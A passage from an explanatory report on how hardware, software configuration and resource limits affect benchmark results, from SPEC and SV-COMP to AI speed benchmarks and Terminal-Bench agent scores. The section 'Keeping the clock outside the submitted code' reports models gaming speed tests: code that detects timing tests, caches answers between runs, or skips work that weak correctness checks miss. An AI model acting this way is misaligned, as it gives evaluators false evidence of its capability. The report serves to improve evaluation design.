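A runner can easily avoid the first and fourth of these slowdowns by assigning cores and memory properly. The second is harder to avoid, because cores on the same processor share a cache and a connection to memory, and BenchExec does not divide these up. The developers offer only one remedy, which is to run fewer tests at once. Clock boosting makes everything faster but makes each result depend more on the other tests running at the same time, since a core can run at 3.4 GHz alone but only 3.0 GHz when all eight are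 busy. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend turning it off when tests run in parallel.

They could not explain the 14% slowdown. Each processor had its own memory and the runs did not communicate, so using the second processor should have made no difference. The slowdown persisted when they repeated the experiment, and they found no sign that overheating, disk access or shared files caused it. It did not appear on two AMD servers, or on the Intel server when they ran a calculator program that used hardly any memory. Some CPAchecker runs took no longer than before, while others took almost twice as long.

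These slowdowns are systematic shifts as long as the neighbours stay the same, but they affect programs unequally. Suppose verifier A needs 100 seconds for a task when running alone, and verifier B needs 110. On a busy processor, A uses a lot of memory and slows down by 22%, while B uses little and doesn't slow down. A now takes 122 seconds and finishes after B, although both ran under the same conditions.

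BenchExec also does not control memory layout. Beyer and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment when layout varies from run to run. Repetition cannot help with link order, which is fixed when the program is built.

### How competitions use a common runner

In a competition between verifiers or solvers, the programs are being tested and the machine is part of the environment. The organisers can therefore collect all the programs and run them on identical machines with the same tasks and limits, so a team gains no advantage from owning a faster server.

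SV-COMP's organisers use BenchExec for this. Since 2016, each team has had to supply a short module, typically under 50 lines, that BenchExec uses to start the verifier and interpret its answers. The organisers publish the files that define the tests, including the limits and the options for each verifier. In 2017, they ran 32 verifiers, and the developers of each one approved its results. StarExec, a shared service where researchers run logic solvers, relied in 2017 on a measuring tool with some of the weaknesses described above, but was using BenchExec by 2023.

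The rules also determine how answers affect ranking. As of 2017, the SAT Competition, for solvers of a basic kind of logical formula, excluded any solver that gave a wrong answer. SMT-COMP, for solvers that also handle features such as arithmetic, ranked entrants by the fewest wrong answers and used correct answers to break ties. SV-COMP gave one or two points for a correct answer and deducted 16 or 32 for a wrong one. A program that runs out of time or memory scores zero on that task in SV-COMP, so a slow environment hurts its score far less than a wrong answer would.

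A common runner doesn't remove every difference in how the programs were prepared. SV-COMP teams submit programs that are ready to run, so each team's choice of compiler, settings and link order is part of its entry. This is reasonable if the competition is meant to find the best finished program, but less helpful to a researcher who wants to know which team had the better algorithm.

### How SPEC lets vendors test their own machines

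The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes the processor benchmarks used in several studies in the previous section, cannot put every entrant on the same machine, because its benchmarks test the machines themselves. Its latest processor suites, released in May 2026, contain 52 benchmarks based on real applications (SPEC, 2026). The committee responsible for the suites includes AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia, whose products the benchmarks compare.

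Under SPEC's run rules, vendors usually do the testing themselves. SPEC supplies the source code, which testers normally may not change, and a program that builds the benchmarks, times them and checks their output. The tester supplies the machine and the compiler and chooses the settings. Each benchmark's result is either the slower time of two runs or the median of three.

SPEC relies on disclosure and assumes that testers are honest, with no independent auditor. Anyone who publishes a result must describe the system in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and must have measured that exact system. The hardware and software must be on general sale within three months. If a tester publishes a result elsewhere, any SPEC member can request the raw file, which the tester must provide within 10 working days.

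These disclosures cover many of the hidden details from the previous section. For example, a SPEC (2023) result for an xFusion server lists the speed and number of the memory modules, the page-size setting, the environment variables, the compiler flags and the defences against Spectre. A reader can use such a list to copy the set-up or compare it with another one, but can't tell from it how much each setting affected the score.

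SPEC also distinguishes two ways of compiling the benchmarks. For a "base" score, the tester must use the same compiler and optimisation flags for all benchmarks in a suite that are written in the same language. For a "peak" score, the tester can choose different flags for each benchmark. The compiler can also use data from a trial run to optimise the program for the paths it usually takes. Base is closer to what a user would get without tuning each program, while peak is closer to what an expert could achieve with more time. Peak scores are optional, but any published on SPEC's website must come with a base score.

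Base settings can still allow aggressive compiler optimization. xFusion's included -O3 and -ffast-math, which lets a compiler reorder floating-point sums. SPEC allows such reordering as long as each benchmark's output matches the expected answer, usually within a set tolerance.

### The Intel compiler case

In 2024, SPEC faulted published results because of an optimisation in Intel's compiler that affected one benchmark, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into formats such as web pages. In a note now on the xFusion result, SPEC states that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a narrowly useful transformation. The same note appears on more than 2,600 results, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. SPEC left the results in its database for historical reference but said it would publish no more that used the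 optimisation.

In its rules for the 2017 suites, SPEC (2020) treated every published result as a claim that the methods used to produce it also speed up a wider class of programs.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers with 60-core Intel processors of successive generations. The newer processor has almost the same core design but higher clock speeds, and its results came from a later compiler without the optimisation. It was faster on nine of the ten integer benchmarks and markedly slower on xalancbmk. The servers came from different manufacturers, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is hard to explain the xalancbmk result except by the missing optimisation.

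TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* cites an estimate by Michael Larabel of Phoronix that the optimisation raised the main multi-copy integer score by about 4%. SPEC calculates that score as the geometric mean of ten benchmarks, multiplying their results together and taking the tenth root. For one benchmark to raise the score by 4% on its own, its result must rise by about 48% (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48).

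Repeating the test or running it in a sandbox would not have revealed the problem. xFusion's three runs of xalancbmk took 182, 181 and 182 seconds, so the measurement was stable. An independent tester with the same machine and compiler would have got the same score, because the optimisation was already in the compiled program. The score accurately measured that program but was a poor guide to how fast the server would run other software.

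For the 2026 suites, SPEC has written a much longer definition of a "benchmark special". SPEC bans an optimisation if, for example, the compiler recognises a benchmark by its name. One way to show that an optimisation is legitimate is to measure a speedup of more than 1.75% in part of an independently written, real-world program, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it. This threshold may be too low, because switching an optimisation on can also change the program's memory layout. That change often alters speed by more than 1.75%, and ten runs of the same build would not average it out.

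### Should the environment be fixed or varied?

The main objection to a standard environment is that a ranking found there may be repeatable but not hold in other environments. The link-order experiments of Mytkowicz and colleagues showed this for compiler settings, and the unexplained 14% slowdown on one Intel server suggests that it can also happen with whole machines. A standard sandbox may even hide the problem, because every tester who uses it gets the same answer.

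SPEC's database covers many environments, but vendors choose them. Vendors may try many combinations of settings and publish only the best results, so the database is closer to a selection of favourable cases than to a random sample.

An alternative is to vary the environment on purpose. Beyer and colleagues describe DataMill, a system that varies the processor model, memory size, link order and other factors across diverse machines, and reboots the machine for each run. Like STABILIZER's randomised layouts, varying the environment turns a systematic shift into noise.

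The gain can be large. Suppose a tester wants to know how much faster program A is than program B. Let the difference vary between set-ups with a standard deviation of σₛ, and between repeated measurements in one set-up with a standard deviation of σₙ. With *m* randomly chosen set-ups and *r* measurements in each, the variance of the average is:

*σₛ² / m + σₙ² / (m × r)*

If σₛ is 4 percentage points and σₙ is 1 point, taking 100 measurements in one set-up reduces the noise to 0.1 points but leaves the 4-point uncertainty about the set-up unchanged. Spreading the 100 measurements across 20 set-ups, with five in each, reduces the total standard deviation to 0.9 points.

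But randomising does not repair a faulty measurement. A runner that never counts the processor time of helper processes will miss it in all 20 set-ups, so the average will be just as wrong. Beyer and colleagues make this criticism of methods that rely on repetition or variation alone. They suggest combining variation with accurate measurement, for instance by using BenchExec to take the measurements inside a system like DataMill.

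A fixed environment is the right choice when the question is about that environment. A company about to buy 500 identical servers wants to know how its software runs on those servers, not on an average of other people's. Fixing the environment also makes sense when reproducing someone else's result or finding out why a program has become slower. Competitions have another reason to fix it, because entrants need to know the limits in advance and be able to check their results. Varying the environment would also multiply the number of runs, to more than eight million if SV-COMP 2017 had used 20 set-ups.

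Varying the environment is better for testing a general claim, such as that one algorithm is faster than another or that an optimisation is worth using. The tester then has to decide which environments to sample. An average over ten old laptops is weak evidence of how a program will perform on new servers. If algorithm A is 10% faster on Intel processors and algorithm B is 10% faster on AMD ones, they would look about equally fast on average, even though the better choice depends on the user's processor.

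A tester should keep resource limits, isolation and the measurement method fixed, because varying them would only add errors. It is better to randomise link order, test order and the choice among supposedly identical machines, since no user cares about them. For things users do choose, such as the processor type, separate results are more useful than an average.

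## Which AI benchmarks score speed, and how do they handle differences between machines?

A few AI benchmarks score running time, so the hardware and software differences that change how fast ordinary programs run also directly affect these scores. Some give a model the task of writing faster code and then time that code. Others time the training of AI models to compare hardware or training methods.

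### Benchmarks that ask models for faster code

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives models 250 pieces of neural-network code written in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. The model has to write GPU kernels that do the same calculation faster. The tasks range from single operations (Level 1) through short sequences of operations (Level 2) to whole networks (Level 3). The speedup is the PyTorch code's time divided by the new code's time, so a value of 2 means the new code takes half as long.

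Ouyang and colleagues produced the original results on an Nvidia L40S, testing one GPU kernel at a time. They did three warm-up runs, then timed 100 more and took the mean. The coefficient of variation was always below 3%, so the mean should be accurate to about 0.3% if the runs are independent. A model's score is the percentage of tasks on which its code is correct and its speedup is above a chosen threshold. The threshold is usually 1, which means that a 1% gain counts as much as a tenfold one.

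Later users of KernelBench have changed the procedure. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes tests on an A100 GPU with 32 warm-up runs, 128 timed runs and a stricter limit on numerical errors. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used an H200 and ten timed runs in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026). They also mention a version 0.1 from KernelBench's developers, with larger problems and more varied test inputs. Two published KernelBench scores may therefore come from different GPUs, numbers of runs and accuracy rules.

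Other benchmarks use real software projects. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes 102 tasks from the history of ten projects, including the numerical library NumPy. Each task starts with code that an expert later made faster. An AI agent gets this code and a performance test, and succeeds if its version still works and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's.

When a task has several tests, GSO combines the speedups with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tests by the sum of the inverse speedups. If a change makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the geometric mean of the two speedups is 10, but the harmonic mean is about 0.2, so the gain on one test does not outweigh the slowdown on the other.

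Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, collected 498 such tasks from nine Python projects. They score each one by dividing the model's speedup by the expert's:

*(T_original / T_model) ÷ (T_original / T_expert) = T_expert / T_model*

The original code's time cancels out, so a score of 0.5 means the model's version takes twice as long as the expert's. SWE-fficiency has no pass mark. It averages the ratios, again with a harmonic mean, and a model can score above 1 if its code runs faster than the experts' code. Ma and colleagues also list AlgoTune, which times solutions to 154 self-contained problems instead of changes to whole projects.

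### How stable are the measurements?

GSO and SWE-fficiency use the same type of Google Cloud virtual machine, with 64 virtual cores and 256 GB of memory. Google offers this type on more than one generation of Intel processor, so the type alone does not determine which processor a benchmark runs on.

Ma and colleagues apply many of the controls that BenchExec provides. Each test gets four virtual cores and 16 GB of memory attached to its own processor. The software that manages the containers runs on separate cores, and all installation happens before timing starts. The standard template times ten runs, though some tasks use more.

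A task qualified only if the expert's change saved more than twice the standard deviation of the running times after the change. For example, a saving of 5 milliseconds is enough if that standard deviation is 2 milliseconds, but not if it is 3. This test and a check that the code still worked left 498 of 1,041 candidate tasks.

To check whether the final score was stable, Ma and colleagues timed the same code changes in three separate evaluations. The scores varied by less than 0.5%, which they take as evidence that differences between models are real. But they repeated only the timing, on one fixed type of machine. The repeats do not show how much a score would change if the model attempted the tasks again.

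That source of variation may be far larger than timing noise. In the stability check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.048, GPT-5 Mini 0.021 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.008. In the paper's main results, the same three models ranked in the opposite order, with scores of 0.024, 0.039 and 0.041. Timing noise of 0.5% cannot explain these differences, but new attempts by the models or a change in the scoring formula might.

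### What a ratio on the same machine cancels

All these benchmarks divide one running time by another, both measured on the same machine. To see the effect, suppose a model writes a new version of a program and an evaluator times it on two machines.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100.0 seconds | 60.0 seconds |
| New version | 92.6 seconds | 61.9 seconds |
| Speedup | 1.08 | 0.97 |

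Machine B runs the baseline in 60% of the time, but this general advantage does not appear in the speedups. One can write the running time of a program on a machine as a product of three factors:

*T = work × slowness × fit*

Work depends only on the program and slowness only on the machine. Fit describes how well or badly this program suits this machine. In a ratio of two times from one machine, slowness cancels:

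*speedup = (work_baseline / work_new) × (fit_baseline / fit_new)*

The fit between the code and the machine does not cancel, because the new version might use a table of stored results that is small enough for machine A's cache but too large for machine B's, or vector instructions that only machine A has. In the example, the ratio of the fits differs between the machines by about 11% (1.08 / 0.97 ≈ 1.11).

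More runs would not remove the 0.11 gap between the two speedups, because it is a systematic shift that depends on both the program and the machine. If each of the four times has an uncertainty of 1%, the gap is more than five times its standard deviation. Memory layout can cause a similar shift even on a single machine, because the baseline and the new version are different programs with different layouts.

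The ratio also cancels only conditions that both runs share. A processor that heats up and slows down between runs still distorts the result, unless the evaluator alternates between the versions. An evaluator who reuses a baseline time from another day or another machine loses much of the benefit.

Whether the difference between machines matters for the score depends on the threshold:

- Under KernelBench's usual threshold of 1, the new version succeeds on machine A and fails on machine B.
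- If a benchmark requires a 10% gain, it fails on both.
- If the baseline is an expert's version and the pass mark is 95% of its speed, as in GSO, it succeeds on both.

### Measured differences between machines

Ouyang and colleagues tested the same model-written GPU kernels on six types of GPU and timed the PyTorch baseline again on each. The share of Level 2 tasks where DeepSeek-R1's kernel ran faster than the baseline ranged from 36% on the L40S to 47% on the A10G. On Level 1, it ranged from 12% to 22%. Some of the GPUs were in dedicated machines and others came from a cloud service, so the chips may not account for all of the difference.

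The effect varied between models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4% on Level 2 on every GPU, but it trailed DeepSeek-R1 by 32 points on the L40S and 43 points on the A10G. R1 led on every GPU, but the ranking of two closely matched models could easily have changed from one GPU to another.

Shetty and colleagues timed models' code changes on machines with 16, 32 and 64 cores. They report that speedups over the original code differed between machines but GSO's pass rate did not, as long as each task had enough computing resources. GSO compares each change with an expert's version, which probably helped because both often rely on the same hardware features. But the best model at the time passed fewer than 5% of tasks on its first attempt, so few changes may have been close enough to the pass mark for the machine to matter. The machine could affect the pass rate more for models that regularly match the experts.

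### How the baseline changes the result

A speedup also depends on how well the baseline uses the machine. PyTorch normally does 32-bit matrix multiplications at full precision. A setting called TF32 lets recent Nvidia GPUs round the inputs to about three decimal digits and use much faster circuits. The original KernelBench baseline left this setting off, so a model could get a large speedup just by using those circuits.

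Zhang and colleagues turned the setting on for the baseline. On Level 2, this alone cut the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models they tested in May 2026, from 1.67 to 0.88, with the same model-written code and the same H200 GPU. Stricter correctness tests reduced it further, to 0.85. Over all three levels, the two changes cut the average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so code that had seemed 43% faster than PyTorch was slower than a properly configured baseline.

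GPT-5.5 still achieved an average speedup of 1.63 on Level 2 in BF16, for which PyTorch already uses the faster circuits, so the result does not mean that it cannot write fast GPU kernels. Whether TF32 belongs in the baseline depends on how much accuracy users need. If a benchmark allows large rounding errors, a model can gain speed by writing kernels that calculate less precisely, so the error limit matters as much as the speed threshold.

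PyTorch can also compile a whole calculation in advance, which usually makes it faster but adds overhead on small operations. On the L40S, DeepSeek-R1's code beat ordinary PyTorch on 12% of Level 1 tasks and compiled PyTorch on 38%. This 26-point difference is larger than any that Ouyang and colleagues found between GPUs.

### Timing code in a simulator

Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, showed that timing noise can easily look like a speedup. They timed 500 C++ programs against exact copies of themselves, so every speedup should have been 1. The mean was 1.12, and the top 5% of the copies seemed 1.91 times as fast.

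Part of this probably comes from averaging ratios. If a program takes 1 second in one run and 2 seconds in another, the speedup is either 0.5 or 2, depending on which run counts as the baseline. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, although nothing has improved, whereas their geometric mean is 1.

To remove the noise, Shypula and colleagues used gem5, a program that simulates a processor in detail. It calculates how long the code would take on the simulated chip, so other work on the real machine does not affect the result. A deterministic program gets the same time in every run. They ran more than 42.8 million simulations to build PIE, a collection of over 77,000 pairs of slower and faster solutions to programming-contest problems. A model's solution counts as an improvement if it is correct and at least 10% faster.

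Simulation also removes the bias from keeping the fastest of several attempts, as Zhang and colleagues do with five attempts per task. If five GPU kernels are equally fast and each measured time has 1% noise, the one with the shortest measured time will look about 1.2% faster than it is, whereas gem5 would give all five the same time.

The drawback is that the results apply to a simulated chip. PIE uses a model of Intel's Skylake design, and any error in that model shifts the results systematically. Two laboratories that use the same simulator can get matching results that share the same error. Simulation also doesn't remove layout effects, which Mytkowicz and colleagues found on their simulated processor.

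Simulation is also slow. Shypula and colleagues stopped each simulation after two minutes, left out some tests that took longer, and warn that a different limit could change the results. Simulation is workable for short contest programs, but much harder for the large projects in GSO. But a tester can simulate several processor designs without owning them, which would help show whether a gain depends on the chip.

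The following table compares how these benchmarks measure speed.

| Benchmark | Hardware | Timed runs | Baseline | What counts as a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | L40S GPU | 100 | PyTorch | Speedup above 1, adjustable |
| KernelBench-Verified | H200 GPU | 10 | PyTorch with TF32 | Average speedup and share above 1 |
| GSO | 64-core cloud machine | Repeated outside the test script | Expert's version | At least 95% of the expert's speed |
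| SWE-fficiency | Four cores of the same type of machine | Usually 10 | Expert's version | No threshold |
| PIE | Simulated Skylake processor | Same result every time | Original program | At least 10% faster |

### Keeping the clock outside the submitted code

Benchmarks that score speed have a problem that ordinary timing tests don't, because a model may be able to raise its score more easily by exploiting the measurement than by improving the code. Ma and colleagues found changes that made the code faster only when it detected that it was running in a timing test. Shetty and colleagues found changes that stored the answer from one run and returned it in the next.

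The clock and the code that reads it must therefore sit where the submitted code cannot alter them. SWE-fficiency starts a new process for every timed run so that stored results do not carry over, and it rejects changes that try to detect the test. GSO moved its repetitions out of the test script that the model sees. BenchExec's accurate accounting would not be enough on its own, because it assumes that programs do not try to interfere.

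An outside clock cannot detect code that skips the work. In one KernelBench task, the model had to replace negative numbers with zero, but the test inputs were all positive. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned the input unchanged, and this was scored as a 374x speedup. The timing was accurate, but the correctness check was too weak. Zhang and colleagues now repeat the check with negative, larger and smaller inputs.

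### How MLPerf compares hardware

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its training suite measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. MLPerf mainly tests the hardware, so it cannot hold the hardware constant. Instead, it limits what submitters can change about the model.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes two divisions that require the same data and quality measure. In the closed division, submitters must use a model mathematically equivalent to the reference version, the same training method and the same data order. They may rewrite the software for their own chips but may adjust only a few settings. In the open division, they may also change the model and the training method.

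A closed result therefore measures hardware and software together. If one company's chip beats another's by 10%, the reason may be a better chip or better GPU kernels. The result is useful to a buyer who will use both the chip and the company's software, but it does not show how fast the chip would be with someone else's software.

Training time also varies by chance. Training usually starts from random numbers and shuffles the data, so one run may need fewer passes through the data than another. MLPerf requires several runs, discards the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest. Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction* lists minimums from three runs for a large language model to 40 for a medical imaging task. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* estimates that averaged results still vary by very roughly 2.5% either way for imaging benchmarks and 5% for others, so a 3% lead on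 a language benchmark could easily be noise.

MLPerf also guards against submissions that reach the target in suspiciously few passes through the data. If a submission needs fewer passes than the reference does with the same settings, MLCommons increases its time to what the expected number of passes would have taken. For example, a system that finishes in 38 minutes after 38 passes would be scored at 40 minutes if the reference needs 40 passes. AMD notes that submitters to a recent round could tune three settings, including the learning rate, but had to match the reference's expected progress.

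Companies usually test their own machines for MLPerf, as they do for SPEC's processor benchmarks. MLPerf's submission rules provide for a review committee, compliance tests and source code that others can use to repeat the result. Published results link to the code and a description of the system, and AMD has issued a guide to reproducing its entries in the version 6.0 round.

*Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) reports that its researchers used public cloud hardware to reproduce most of the MLPerf entries then available, and got times in line with the official ones. This is some evidence that those early entries were reliable, but outsiders can check a result this way only if they can get enough of the same hardware.

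### How AlgoPerf compares training methods

AlgoPerf, also from MLCommons, tests training algorithms, the methods that adjust a model's numbers as it learns, while keeping the hardware and models fixed. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced it because researchers had no convincing way to tell which algorithms were faster. Entrants submit their algorithms through a restricted interface that prevents them from altering the model.

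Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, ran 13 submissions on nine training tasks, each with a quality target and a time limit. For each task, they divide a submission's time by that of the fastest submission, then combine the results into a score that reaches 1 only if an algorithm is fastest on every task. Here too, the division cancels out the effect of a slow machine, but a submission's score can change when someone enters a faster one.

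AlgoPerf has had to change its reference hardware from eight V100 GPUs to four A100s. The organisers recalibrated the time limits, because a limit that was tight on the old machines could have been generous on the new ones. Submitters can set the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) for each task to make full use of the GPU's memory. An algorithm that benefits from larger batches may therefore gain from a GPU with more memory, so a ranking on four A100s may not hold on other hardware.

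The software is not fully fixed, because entrants can use either of two AI libraries, PyTorch or JAX. This choice affected the results. The PyTorch version of an algorithm called Schedule-Free AdamW came first, and PyTorch submissions took the top three places. The equivalent JAX version ranked lower and reached the target on a different set of tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute this to differences in running time between the libraries.

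One alternative is to count training steps instead of seconds, which makes the score depend much less on the machine's speed. When Kasimbeg and colleagues tried this, algorithms with slow but effective steps, such as the JAX version of Muon, scored slightly better. Their comparison still excluded runs that had missed the time limit, so speed kept some influence on the results. Step counts also ignore how long each step takes. An algorithm that halves the number of steps but makes each one three times slower takes 50% longer to train a model.

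## How do memory, processor and time limits change the scores of AI agents?

An agent's score can depend on its machine's speed and memory, even though most agentic benchmarks give no points for speed. Each Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a container with software and files, a reference solution, a set of tests, and limits on memory, processor cores and time. To solve a task, an agent may have to install a machine-learning library, compile a large program and run tests for several minutes. All of this counts against the limits, and an agent that exceeds them usually fails the task.

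A container that has used up its share of processor time only runs more slowly, so an agent with too few cores gets less done before the time limit. But when a container needs too much memory, the operating-system kernel kills one or more of its processes.

The number of cores can also affect memory use. Many build tools start one compile job for every core they detect. Inside a container, they sometimes detect all the host machine's cores, even if the container may use only a few. A tool that detects 64 cores may start 64 jobs and run out of memory. The AI company Z.ai fixed such a problem in one Terminal-Bench task by limiting the number of visible cores.

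### Guaranteed allocation and hard limit

Software that manages containers usually has two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount it reserves for a container in advance, and the hard limit is the amount at which the system kills the container. With a guaranteed allocation of 4 GB and a hard limit of 12 GB, a container can always use 4 GB and can borrow up to 8 GB more if the machine has it free.

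Now suppose both settings are 4 GB. An agent's program uses 3.7 GB for ten minutes and then needs 4.1 GB for one second. The system kills the container, and the agent fails the task. With the higher hard limit, the container would have kept running.

Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and a number of cores for each task, and Anthropic had used these figures as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit. The leaderboard's sandbox provider followed the same figures but let containers exceed them temporarily.

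Kills triggered by brief memory spikes are partly random, but they bias scores downward, because a kill can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six resource configurations, using the same Claude model, agent program and tasks each time. The strictest configuration enforced the recommended resources exactly (1x), and the loosest had no cap.

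| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The drop in errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the success rate hardly changed. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the agents that crashed were not on track to find a correct solution.

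The success rates alone can't confirm this. If crashes occurred at random and the model would otherwise have solved 60% of the tasks, cutting the error rate by 3.7 percentage points would have raised the score by about 2.2 points. The measured rise was close to that, but it was also too small to distinguish from zero. The explanation therefore rests on what Anthropic saw in the failed attempts.

Above 3x, errors dropped by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Each prevented crash can add at most one success, so fewer crashes explain less than half of this gain. According to Anthropic, the agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries or running heavy test suites.

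Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both settings for every task and choose the hard limit so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a hard limit of three times the recommended resources reasonable. However, whether a difference is within noise depends on how many runs the tester does, so a real 2-point effect can pass unnoticed in a small experiment and become significant in a larger one.

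The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. The success rate rose steadily with memory and was 1.54 percentage points higher at 5x than at 1x. SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, so a smaller effect is plausible. Anthropic reports no significance test for this result. With 2,270 attempts per setting and a success rate of around 75%, simple sampling error would give the difference a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points, so the evidence is weaker than for Terminal-Bench.

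### How a limit can favour one strategy

A memory limit affects some agents more than others because they solve the same task in different ways. In a Terminal-Bench task called bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some agents begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works when there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Others write the code for the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

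The memory setting may therefore determine which of these models scores better on the task. Both approaches are reasonable, since a programmer with a large workstation would probably install the packages, while one who writes software for a small device might have to do without them. But a reader can't tell from a single score which of these situations it reflects.

### Do other companies' models respond in the same way?

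Anthropic repeated the main experiment on several of its own models and found an effect in the same direction, though its size varied. It believed that other companies' models behave similarly, but had not rigorously tested either this or the time-of-day effect.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 closed models from four companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without them. The table shows results for six of the models.

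| Model | Score with limits | Score without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues summarise the gain as roughly 5 to 10 points. In their data, the gains of the 13 models average 5.6 points and range from 0.7 to 11.9. All 13 scores rose, so the effect is not limited to Claude. The gain for any single model is much less certain, because each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 points.

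The limits also change how models compare. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Gemini 3 Flash with limits but led it by 8 points without them. The weakest models gained least, probably because extra time and memory don't help an agent that can't solve the task.

Because Gupta and colleagues removed both kinds of limit together, their results do not show how much each contributed. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time under the limits, which suggests that time mattered a great deal. They also saw the evaluator's own equipment use up the agent's time. The agent had to wait and retry when the model's API was overloaded, and the downloads that nearly every task needs took longer when several tasks shared one machine's network connection.

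### Time limits

A time limit covers the model's writing, the commands it runs and any delays in between. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task with a 30-minute limit. If its host delivers 100 tokens per second, the writing takes about 17 minutes. At 50 tokens per second it takes about 33, and the agent fails even though the model and its decisions are the same. Anthropic points out that a company testing its own model can reserve hardware, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

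In Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts had reached the time limit. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI, though the two programs ran different models. About 12% of the attempts that reached the limit still passed, because the tests check whatever the agent has left behind.

Buchanan and colleagues then gave some agents up to 32 times the normal time limit. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex CLI than with Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's basic agent program. With the longer limit, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 therefore lowers scores at the normal limit mostly by making the models slower, rather than less capable.

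Even with more time, the smaller open models levelled off well below a full score. For most agents, few of the remaining failures were due to time limits.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, Anthropic reports a score of 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the normal time limits. The score was 92.1% with the repairs then available for version 2.1 and a four-hour limit, about four times the usual one. The 10-point difference combines both changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit.

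A time limit can affect one model much more than another. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a test of small coding agents, the time limit stopped 12.6% of a 31-billion-parameter model's runs on one set of tasks but only 0.3% of a much smaller model's runs. The two models ran on different equipment, and the larger model's tests included an artificial delay, so size is not the only possible reason for the difference. Whatever the reason, a faster machine could help the larger model far more.

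### Task environments that change by themselves

Limits are only one part of a task's environment that can be wrong. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 using AI auditors, records of earlier attempts, user reports and human review. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, although people had reviewed the tasks carefully before release. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect:

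- In 16 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed, so the tests could reject a valid solution.
- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release.
- In eight tasks, the resources or the set-up could make a correct solution fail.

The second kind of defect is called drift. Terminal-Bench 2.0 kept the software inside its containers constant, but agents also download packages and read web pages while they work. If a package changes, a solution that worked in January may fail in June. Drift shifts scores systematically with the date, so two scores from the same version of a benchmark may not be comparable if they were measured six months apart. The maintainers' release note, Terminal-Bench (2026), lists nine tasks with this problem instead of 12, so the count seems to depend on the definition.

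Rerunning the reference solution is a simple way to detect drift. If a solution known to be correct no longer passes, the task has changed. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check because their cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. To repair a task, they removed the outside dependency where they could and otherwise pinned it to a specific version.

Where resource limits were too tight, they raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed, or to a figure close to the task author's original proposal. They chose this rule because it is easy to check and does not involve adjusting each task until a desired share of agents passes. But the rule only guarantees enough resources for the reference solution, and an agent that takes a different approach may need much more.

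After the repairs, Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gaining the most. The ranking hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved by more than three places. This is less reassuring for close contests, because the agents ranged from weak to very strong and their broad order would probably have survived large errors. A move of three places also matters a lot near the top of a leaderboard.

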